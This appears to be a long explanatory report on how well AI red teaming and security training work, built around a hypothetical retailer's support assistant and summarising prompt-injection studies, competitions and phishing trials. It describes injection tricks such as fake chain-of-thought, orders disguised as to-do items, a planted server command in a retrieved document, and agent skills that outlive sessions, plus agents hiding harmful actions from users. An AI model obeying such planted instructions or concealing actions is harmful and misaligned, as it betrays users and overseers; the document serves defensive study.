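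Like the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI's second result, the rise from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, doesn't fit the formula for independent attempts. The formula would give almost 100%, because the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43²⁵, which is less than one in a billion.

The calculation goes wrong because 57% is an average over very different scenarios. Suppose an attempt had a 71% chance of succeeding in four fifths of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, as CAISI measured. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them need many scenarios in which a single attempt almost never works, because even a 10% chance per attempt would grow to 93% over 25 attempts.

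Success rates depended partly on the attacker's goal. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The script task often succeeded, and would give an attacker access to the user's computer. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but one success could ruin a small company. The retailer should therefore ask its red team for a separate success rate for each harm.

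Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences, choosing for each the kind of adaptive attack they expected to work best. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 3 | Over 95% against each |
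| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Screening models | 4 | Over 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 2 | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

These figures depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, whether or not the researchers added a defence. Their automated search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, so some defences reduced its success rate. But a company that had relied on the standard attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini needed no protection. Successful searches typically needed only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

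The study also included a contest in which more than 500 people attacked ten models, with and without five of the defences. They produced 265 successful attacks against a defence that marks trusted text and 69 against MELON, which runs the agent twice. Most submissions failed. In one MELON scenario, between 0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. The claim that people succeeded in every scenario means only that at least one attack worked in each. For a defence that will face many attackers, whether any attack works matters more than the percentage that do.

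### Two public competitions and what their rates count

Larger contests show how models compare under the same kind of attack. Gray Swan ran two of them with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. The second took place in late 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues published its results in March 2026. In both, participants attacked simulated agents without knowing which model they faced.

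| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What counts as a success | The agent breaks a rule of its deployment | The agent does something harmful and, in most scenarios, also hides it from the user |
| Published success rate | 12.7% of user sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of chats, depending on the model |
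| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The published success rates differ so much mainly because the organisers used different denominators. The first competition counted sessions, which could include several attempts. The second counted chats, each of which was a single attempt, and participants saw the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dividing the second competition's successes by its 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%, almost the same as the first competition's rate per session. Even the rates per attempt are only loosely comparable, because the models and scenarios changed and the second competition defined success more strictly.

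That definition excludes some harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the second competition, took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but the attack also met the other requirements in only about half of these cases, which gives the published 8.5%. The excluded cases still matter to a retailer whose assistant leaks an address, even if the assistant admits it afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest model, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts. Participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the published results, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

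The rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants in the second competition could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would seldom know. But each attack had to work in a single turn, whereas a real attacker could build up to a request over several. Dziemian and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind.

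For the retailer, the first competition's most useful result may be that attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Participants chose their own routes and targets, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a red team should spend at least as much time on gift notes as on the chat window.

Attacks that beat robust models often work on weaker ones too, but the reverse is less common. Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, and 44% to 81% succeeded. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this asymmetry. A red team with a small budget could start with attacks known to work on the models that are hardest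 to attack.

A few people were responsible for many of the successful attacks. One participant wrote a template that presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. According to Kahn, the top performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for persuading models to comply.

A large crowd without experts can fail to break a system. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited strangers to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was trained to resist prompt injection. But people sent only about three emails each and rarely got a reply, so they had little chance to learn from their failures.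 The assistant also inferred that it was probably part of an exercise. At first it read the emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval then had it process each email separately.

Gray Swan's latest and largest competition ran until November 2, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn's article appeared two weeks before it ended, so it doesn't include results. Kahn reports that in the first contest, in 2024, participants could jailbreak some models within minutes and nearly all within about a day. Models have since become much harder to beat, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

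### People and programs as attackers

If skilled people are scarce, it matters how well programs can replace them. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours people, because up to 500 of them tried each scenario and the program had one run of at most 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

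On one hacking platform, however, automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden password. They counted all of a user's attempts at one challenge as one case. Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

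These figures don't show that automation caused the difference, because users chose whether to automate. Somebody who writes an attack program probably knows more and gives up less easily than somebody who types a few messages out of curiosity. The labelling also biases the comparison. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so people who tried briefly and left were mostly counted as manual failures. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.

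More than half of the 347 "automated" cases were hybrids, in which the user had also worked by hand. These hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated cases. Users had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve by hand in minutes, so the two methods were used on different mixtures of challenges. A fair test would randomly assign users of similar skill to one method or the other and give everyone the same time.

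The data include examples of what automated and manual attacks are each good for. A program got a chatbot to reveal a protected database table on its 614th attempt, after most people would have stopped. A person got a model to reveal a secret in only 12 attempts by asking for it as part of a riddle.

Attack programs have improved since then. Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained by having it attack other models while they learned to resist. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its products. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from Gray Swan's second competition and succeeded far more often than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human participants when it had to write an attack without testing it first.

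Here people had already chosen the scenarios, the goals and the places where an attacker could insert text. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. A program like this could search the retailer's gift notes for a working attack more thoroughly than any human tester, but someone first has to realise that an attacker could use gift notes.

### What a red team costs

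Prize money understates the cost of the two competitions, because most participants worked for little or nothing and the totals exclude computing, judging and the staff who built the scenarios. The competitions paid out $171,800 and $40,000, each about $86 per participant, which is less than Mink and colleagues paid for a single 90-minute interview. The prizes came to about $3 per successful attack in the first competition and $5 in the second. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, plus $14,600 for the seven best participants.

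Even free software can take up staff time. CAISI's engineers, for example, spent several days just repairing and extending AgentDojo. Testers may also have to read a great deal of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say teams need ways for people to step back from it and get support.

Running the model costs little by comparison, at least for a text assistant. Irarrázaval spent a little over $500 on 6,000 emails, or about eight cents each. At that price, the retailer could try 40 attacks 25 times each for about $80. Google also took the flood of messages for fraud and suspended the assistant's email account for three days, which Irarrázaval hadn't planned for.

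Almost no company could build an automated attacker like GPT-Red, because it took about as much computing as the corresponding stage of training for OpenAI's recent models. Companies may be able to afford to use someone else's. Gray Swan reports that in a 2025 study with Stanford, AI agents did better than most human professionals at breaking into a company's network, at a fraction of the cost. However, Gray Swan sells security testing, and the study tested attacks on ordinary computer systems, not on a model.

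## Whether red-team findings make systems safer

A red team's findings make a system safer only if someone acts on them. Suppose the retailer's testers have shown that a customer can plant a phishing link in a gift note, and that the attack worked in 6 of 25 attempts. Someone at the retailer has to judge how serious the problem is and decide who should fix it. The engineers could delete unknown links from the assistant's replies, which takes a little ordinary code. They could stop the assistant from reading gift notes, but then it couldn't answer questions about them. Or they could ask the language model's supplier to train it to ignore planted instructions, but they would have to wait for that.

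After the repair, the testers run the attack again. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the attack failed 19 times out of 25 before the repair. If it still worked 24% of the time, there would be about a 6% chance (0.76¹⁰) that ten attempts would all fail, and about a 0.1% chance that 25 would. The testers also have to vary the attack, because a filter that catches the original gift note may miss a paraphrase.

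### How many findings companies repair

Cobalt sells penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. According to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), its customers had repaired 21% of the serious flaws in systems built on generative AI, compared with 69% of serious flaws in systems of all kinds. The rate for AI has since risen to 38%, still the lowest for any type of test, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), an analysis of more than 16,500 Cobalt tests. About a third of the findings in AI systems were high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests.

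Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, told SC Media that AI development teams often lack security knowledge and that many build on somebody else's model. If a flaw is in the model, the customer has to wait for the supplier to release a better version.

Customers seem to have started with the easy repairs. In Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report*, which covers tests from 2022 to 2025, the serious flaws that customers repaired took an average of 19 days to fix, less than for any other type of test. A year later the average was 36 days. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* attributes the increase to teams taking on harder flaws, which require redesigning the system or retraining the model. That is plausible, but the average would also have risen if teams had become slower. Neither average includes flaws that are still open.

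Cobalt benefits from numbers that make AI systems look badly in need of testing, and its customers aren't a random sample of companies. It also reports that organisations with continuous testing programmes are 4.5 times as likely as others to resolve critical findings within three days. Cobalt sells such programmes, and the companies that buy them may have cared more about security to begin with. Timing may also explain part of the gap between AI and other systems, because companies have been testing language models for only a few years and more of the findings may be too recent for engineers to have fixed.

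Managers may not know how much remains unrepaired. In the survey for Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 57% of security leaders said that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed.

Findings also go unaddressed in ordinary computer security, even where the stakes are high. In 2018 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported on tests of American weapon systems. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) recounts one case in which 19 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment were still there. The testers used the same flaws to take control of the system, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to apply it. Other officials dismissed test results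 as unrealistic.

A later audit by the US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General found that parts of the department still didn't consistently fix the flaws its red teams had found, or list the unfixed ones in their repair plans. The reasons MeriTalk lists include that the department hadn't assessed how the flaws would affect its missions and hadn't prioritized the repairs.

### Retraining a model on the attacks

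Developers can train a model on red-team attacks, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's announcement of July 2026, GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the models trained alongside it earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. As these models improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections to train GPT-5.6.

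GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for people, in scenarios from Gray Swan's second competition. These scenarios were not used in GPT-Red's training.

The models that trained on GPT-Red's attacks became harder to fool. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of attack, "fake chain-of-thought", presumably text that imitates the model's own reasoning. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded against it. OpenAI also found that the model hadn't become safer merely by refusing more or doing less.

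The 0.05% figure is the least informative for the retailer, because it measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training material. A different attacker might succeed more often. The other results compare successive models, which differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from red teaming. Still, the fall from 95% to under 10% is large and concerns an attack that the red-teaming program discovered, so it is some evidence that red teaming helped.

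The experiment by He and colleagues showed that more attacks don't necessarily make better training material. They ran two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks with two small models, then used two methods to retrain each model on the successful attacks. In reinforcement learning, the model practised and earned a reward if it finished the user's task without obeying the attacker. In imitation, it learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no attack. The researchers tested the models on 40 tasks on which simple attacks were already known to work, using three kinds of attack that the retraining hadn't included. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three. The last column is for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack program.

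| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith always supplied the larger collection of attacks. News reports in November 2026 covered its weaker defence in three of the four rows, but most of the difference comes from the top row. In the other rows the two programs differ by one or two tasks, and on the Llama model their collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The comparison is also between two retrained models, so it doesn't show that retraining made either one easier to hijack than the original.

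PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on the Qwen model and 2,112 on the Llama model, and they gave the best defence in every row, so size wasn't the problem. The difference lies in how PIPETTE rewards its attacker. A language model writes down the trick behind each successful attack, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, or disguising an order as an item on a to-do list. The program condenses these descriptions into 32 basic tricks. A second language model then scores how fully the known tricks explain a new attack, from 0 to 1. A successful attack with score *e* earns a bonus proportional to 1 − *e*, and a failed one earns none. The program rebuilds its list of tricks every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops earning the bonus.

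He and colleagues used the same score to test their explanation. If an attack program keeps finding new tricks, its growing collection should explain more of the attacks that other people have invented. RL-Hammer's score on one such set levelled off at about 0.20 for the Qwen model, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But nobody has checked the scoring model's judgements against people's, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause. OpenAI's earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes ways to make automated attacks more varied while keeping them effective.

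Retraining can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the Llama model finished 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining and about 16% after learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. He and colleagues think that such models learn to stop whenever the data looks suspicious. With their full method, which also gives the model feedback on individual words, the Llama model finished 41%. Attackers with about 250 tries per task hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way.

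### What a clean report proves

If the testers find nothing, the retailer has learned that these people, with this much time and access, couldn't break this version of the assistant, and the next monthly retraining will produce a different version. A clean report based only on known attacks may mean very little. *PISmith* (2026), the paper that introduced the attack program, reports that every fixed attack in one test failed against the small model GPT-5-nano, while the program reached a success rate of 95%.

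A team that does find flaws leaves open how many it has missed. Two teams that test the same system separately make a rough estimate possible, by a method that biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws in the retailer's system, team B finds 10, and 4 of them are on both lists. B has found 4 of A's 12 flaws, or a third. If B also found a third of all the flaws there are, then its 10 make up a third of the total:

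total ≈ (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves about 12 unfound. With numbers this small, changing the overlap by one shifts the estimate a good deal. Three shared flaws would give a total of 40, with 21 unfound, and five would give 24, with 7 unfound. If neither team finds a flaw, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so there is no estimate.

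The estimate is also likely to be too low, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the system has 84 flaws, of which four are obvious to any team and 80 are obscure. Team A finds the four obvious flaws and eight obscure ones, and Team B finds the same four and six obscure ones. If both teams find obscure flaws at random, there is about an even chance that they have none of those in common. The teams would then have found 12 and 10 flaws with 4 in common, as before, but 66 flaws would remain undiscovered instead of 12.

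The method also assumes that the teams work independently. Testers who took the same courses and use the same tools will look in the same places, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Dividing the work between the teams can raise the estimate. If team A tests the chat window and team B tests the order database, they will share few findings even if the system has few flaws.

Testers of language models also have to decide what counts as one flaw. PISmith's 7,132 successful attacks on the Qwen model would be thousands of flaws if each prompt counted separately, but perhaps a handful if the testers grouped prompts that use the same trick.

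### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk of AI comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They examined six exercises from public reports, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led developers to withhold the model. Only half of the public reports gave examples of the testers' findings. Many were vague about repairs, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers had dealt with the problem.

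They also doubt that the tests looked for the right problems. Crowd workers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce. A company's own testers may never recommend cancelling a release, and outside testers who might recommend it have no power to enforce it. Feffer and colleagues found that 104 research papers used "red teaming" for work as different as handwriting prompts and poisoning training data, so a regulator learns very little from being told only that a model has been red-teamed.

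Even a clear finding can take a long time to have an effect. Researchers told OpenAI about an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data, but the company changed the product only after they published the finding 90 days later. Feffer and colleagues count this among the rare cases in which a developer visibly responded.

None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this alone is weak evidence against red teaming, since companies usually test a product before release so that they can repair it and then release it. The lack of a record of repairs is a more serious criticism, though Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could see only what companies had disclosed. They also found that in all six cases red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

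Interviews with testers reveal some of what happens out of public view. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began after the developers had finished the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that point means a delay. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win.

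Another tester's team broke into an AI weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. The managers at first liked the disaster reports the team invented and considered using them to promote the product on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. The tester told Ren and colleagues that the flaw was in the system's basic design and that the defenders had no way to fix it.

Some companies tested only what a regulator would check. Testers of one government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the chatbot to use them. This method would not detect a leaked address or a fraudulent refund. An engineer at an online shopping platform said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

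Red teams often had little standing to object. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. These accounts can't show how common such pressure is, because more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, several worked at universities, and Ren and colleagues heard mostly the testers' side. But they suggest why a finding might never lead to a fix, even when everybody agrees that it is real.

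People who run red teams mostly don't claim that one exercise makes a system safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue for repeated rounds of attack and repair, which make attacks more expensive. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a cycle for a browser agent, in which an automated attacker looks for weaknesses so that the company can patch them before criminals use them. OpenAI also treats GPT-Red as an addition to human testers, other safeguards and monitoring.

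The best evidence that red-teaming is more than theatre comes from testing a system before and after a fix, as OpenAI did for fake chain-of-thought attacks. However, OpenAI ran those tests itself and chose which results to publish. Feffer and colleagues want developers to report what each red-teaming exercise cost, whether it met goals set in advance, and what they changed because of it.

Even a successful retest doesn't show that the retailer will suffer fewer break-ins. Showing that would require comparing incidents at companies with and without red teams, and the figures from Cobalt, OpenAI and the US military auditors don't include such a comparison. A simple comparison could also mislead, because companies that hire red teams may be more attractive targets, and may notice more attacks once their testers have shown them what to look for. Without a comparison, the argument that red teaming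 prevents harm depends on the assumption that real attackers would have found and used the flaws that the testers found and the engineers repaired.

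## Training engineers and other staff in machine learning security

Training is meant to prevent flaws that a red team would otherwise have to find. Suppose an engineer at the retailer is about to give the support assistant a database login that can read every customer's orders. A course might teach the engineer that the assistant can follow instructions a stranger writes in a gift note. For the course to prevent an attack, the engineer then has to take the danger seriously, remember it under a deadline and build something different. The new design has to fix the flaw, and the flaw has to be one that an attacker would have used.

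Some of the benefit of training is lost at each step between teaching engineers and removing flaws. If 80% of engineers understood a course, half of those changed a design because of it, and half of the changes removed a real flaw, the course would have led 20% of engineers to remove a flaw. Many evaluations of security courses measure only the first step, whether engineers understood the material, usually with a quiz or a questionnaire.

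### What current courses contain

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course at Portland State University in which students build applications on language models and then attack them. In one exercise, students start with an agent that can run any command on a database, and find that a user can tell it to delete the table of users. They then work with a safer agent that can run only one prepared query, which looks up the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for a given username. Ordinary program code rejects any username with characters other than letters and digits.

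The repair prevents the deletion, but the agent will still look up anybody's password hash for anyone who asks. The retailer would also need the program to take the customer's identity from the login, so that the model can't choose whose orders to read. A student who memorised the steps from the exercise could easily miss this.

In another exercise, students attack an agent that can search documents and run commands on a server. A document about the Pokémon Bulbasaur lists a server command among the creature's abilities. When a user asks about Bulbasaur, the agent retrieves the document and runs the command.

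In a shorter activity focused on threat modelling at the University of Washington Tacoma, 22 students decided whether to install three "skills", add-ons that contain written instructions for an AI agent (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026, *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*). Each skill was useful but carried a risk. One wrote reminders into its own instruction file, where they could influence later sessions. Another acted without asking for the user's consent each time, and the third kept the agent running after the session ended.

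The program code in all three skills was harmless, so students who checked only the code would find nothing wrong. Students had to work out on a worksheet what each skill was for, what it allowed the agent to do and how that could harm the user. They then had to approve the skill, reject it or ask for changes. They ran a security scanner only after making this decision, and then reconsidered it.

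Staff who don't write code need different training. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the work among leaders, engineers, operations staff, compliance staff and red teams. The retailer's operations staff would have to learn to respond to a prompt injection by restricting access to the model, filtering its replies and saving the messages for investigation, because disconnecting an infected computer wouldn't stop it. The paper doesn't list the people who answer customers' complaints, though they might be the first to notice a poisoned assistant giving wrong answers.

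### What students learned about poisoning

Kakkad and colleagues tested hands-on teaching with two hacking puzzles. They recruited 15 students at Carnegie Mellon who were enthusiastic about security or hacking contests, and paid each $50 for an hour. Ten specialised in information security and only two in artificial intelligence. The students had 15 minutes for each puzzle and answered questions about their attitudes before and after.

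Twelve students solved the first puzzle, an ordinary model-training task in which they typed sentences into a product classifier until it was at least 80% confident about six test cases. Nobody solved the second, in which they had to poison the bakery chatbot. The results therefore show that most of these students could train a small model, but not that any of them learned to carry out a poisoning attack. About half still thought 15 minutes was enough for the second puzzle, and the others suggested 30 minutes on average.

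Students' attitudes shifted slightly after the puzzles. More of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought hacking contests were a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning. They became a little less enthusiastic about contests as a way to learn security. Kakkad and colleagues had no comparison group, and the students, who had just spent half an hour attacking a model, could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The researchers also did not test whether the students could recognise poisoned data or protect a chatbot from it.

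Kakkad and colleagues recommend such contests for industry as well. None of the 12 professionals they surveyed mentioned contests as a way of keeping up with attacks on machine learning. Most of those who kept up used online sources, especially social media.

The Tacoma activity has a similar weakness. Eleven of the 22 students answered the surveys both before and after it. Their confidence in judging a skill rose on all four questions, and in their written answers they paid more attention to what a skill allows an agent to do. But Wen and colleagues cite research in which developers overestimated their security awareness, so a student who feels more confident after a course may approve risky add-ons faster.

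### Knowledge improves more than behaviour

Studies of general security training give a better idea of what happens after a course. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined the results of 69 studies, measuring effects in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.46. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 85% of untrained people.

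The effect on behaviour was 0.36, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 64% of untrained people. Its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero or large. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field has become "extremely good at changing these precursors to behaviour", but not the behaviour itself. The figures support a milder conclusion, that training probably affects behaviour less than it affects the precursors, though the size of the difference is unknown.

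*The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, covers studies of ordinary computer users, and its literature search ended in August 2023. Engineers have more technical background than most of these users, but they have to do something harder than avoid a suspicious link.

There is little separate evidence for the middle step of the chain, in which knowledge leads to concern, because the survey by Kakkad and colleagues doesn't establish this link.

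### Trained programmers still write insecure code

Secure programming is the well-studied field closest to machine learning security. *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) examined 94 programs from a contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It. Teams had just under two weeks to write a tamper-proof log, a link between a bank and a cash machine, or a database with access rules. They earned points for speed and features and lost points when rival teams broke their programs.

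In USENIX's *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020), about three-quarters of the teams were completing a 24-week online course sequence that included software security and cryptography. Participants had been developing software for 8.9 years on average. The researchers still found 182 different vulnerabilities across the 94 programs.

Only 21% of programs contained a careless slip in an otherwise sound defence, whereas 78% had a flaw that came from misunderstanding security. Many of the misunderstandings concerned protections that aren't obvious. For instance, a team might encrypt its log so that attackers couldn't read it, but do nothing to stop them from altering it.

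Votipka and colleagues checked the lecture slides and found that the course had covered every protection the contest required. Only 5% of the teams from the course left out the obvious ones, but 55% left out at least one of the less obvious ones. Telling people about a protection once was often not enough to make them use it, so a course should probably spend most of its time on the less obvious protections. For the retailer, requiring customers to log in is an obvious protection, while treating a gift note as a possible source of instructions is a less obvious one.

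The researchers detected no difference in the kinds of flaws between teams that took the course and other teams. This is not strong evidence against training, because teams weren't assigned to the course at random, and the other teams had entered a security contest with a first prize of $4,000, so they may have learned the same things elsewhere. The contests also took place between 2014 and 2016 and did not involve machine learning. Programmers now often have an AI write the code, so training has to affect what they ask for and what they check.

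Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee secure code, even in a small task. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an experiment in which Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 students to write code for storing passwords. Half were explicitly told to store them securely, and the rest believed the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. Some students who understood the security concepts still wrote insecure solutions. In a follow-up study, copying and pasting code improved security, presumably because some of the copied code was better than what participants would have written themselves.

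Practice with feedback may work better than lectures. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers completed ten short programming tasks, used a code-analysis tool to secure five other pieces of code, and then repeated the original tasks without the tool. Their work improved, especially if they had used the researchers' own tool rather than another one. The improvement was greatest for flaws with a simple, recurring pattern, such as failing to check what a user has typed. Because participants repeated the same ten tasks, some of the gain may have come from practice alone. The study also provides little evidence about problems such as prompt injection, which has no simple pattern that an engineer can search for.

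### Phishing training at a hospital system

The largest and most careful trials of security training are about phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. They are indirectly relevant to machine learning because a stolen staff password could give an attacker the retailer's model and database.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The health system randomly divided them into five groups and sent everyone a simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw either a page to read or an interactive exercise, each in a general version or one adapted to the email. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

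Across the ten emails, an average of 13.8% of recipients clicked in the untrained group, compared with 12.0% in the trained groups. The difference of 1.7 percentage points was statistically significant, but small compared with the effect of the email's wording. A fake Outlook password reset fooled 1.8% of recipients, and a fake change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

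In a large organisation, even a small drop in the click rate can prevent many clicks. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that a filter with a 99.9% success rate would still let about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month reach the health system's staff. If those emails were as persuasive as the ones in the trial, training would prevent about 260 clicks a month and leave about 1,800. Training helps less against an attacker who needs only one click. If 20 employees receive the same email and decide independently, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from about 95% to 92%.

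Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence of learning, because employees who finished a page of plain text showed no such reduction. But the interactive version took more effort to finish, so the employees who finished it may have been more conscientious to begin with.

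Yearly security courses made no visible difference in a study by Ho and colleagues. Employees who had finished the course within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had finished it more than a year earlier. All employees had to take the course, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who had never taken it.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports an earlier trial with a worse result, at a company with about 14,000 participating employees. Half of them saw a training page if they clicked on a phishing email. Over 15 months, 801 people in the trained half clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The researchers suggest that the page may have made employees overconfident in the company's protection. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that phishing training helped a little by serving as a periodic reminder.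 Employees rarely read the content, and rewards didn't improve their behaviour.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports much more positive results. At an organisation with over 1,300 employees, susceptibility to phishing fell by 52% within six to eight months of regular simulations and immediate feedback. The researchers couldn't fully rule out other causes, such as differences between the emails.

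They also report that about 70% of those who fell for one email didn't do so again, which sounds like learning but needn't be. Each employee received about ten emails, and at least 35.5% of employees fell for one or more. If everybody had the same fixed chance of clicking and never learned anything, that chance would be about 4.3% per email:

1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰ ≈ 0.355

If everyone were equally likely to click, about 81% of the people who clicked at least once would have clicked exactly once. The actual figure is lower, probably because some people are more gullible than others.

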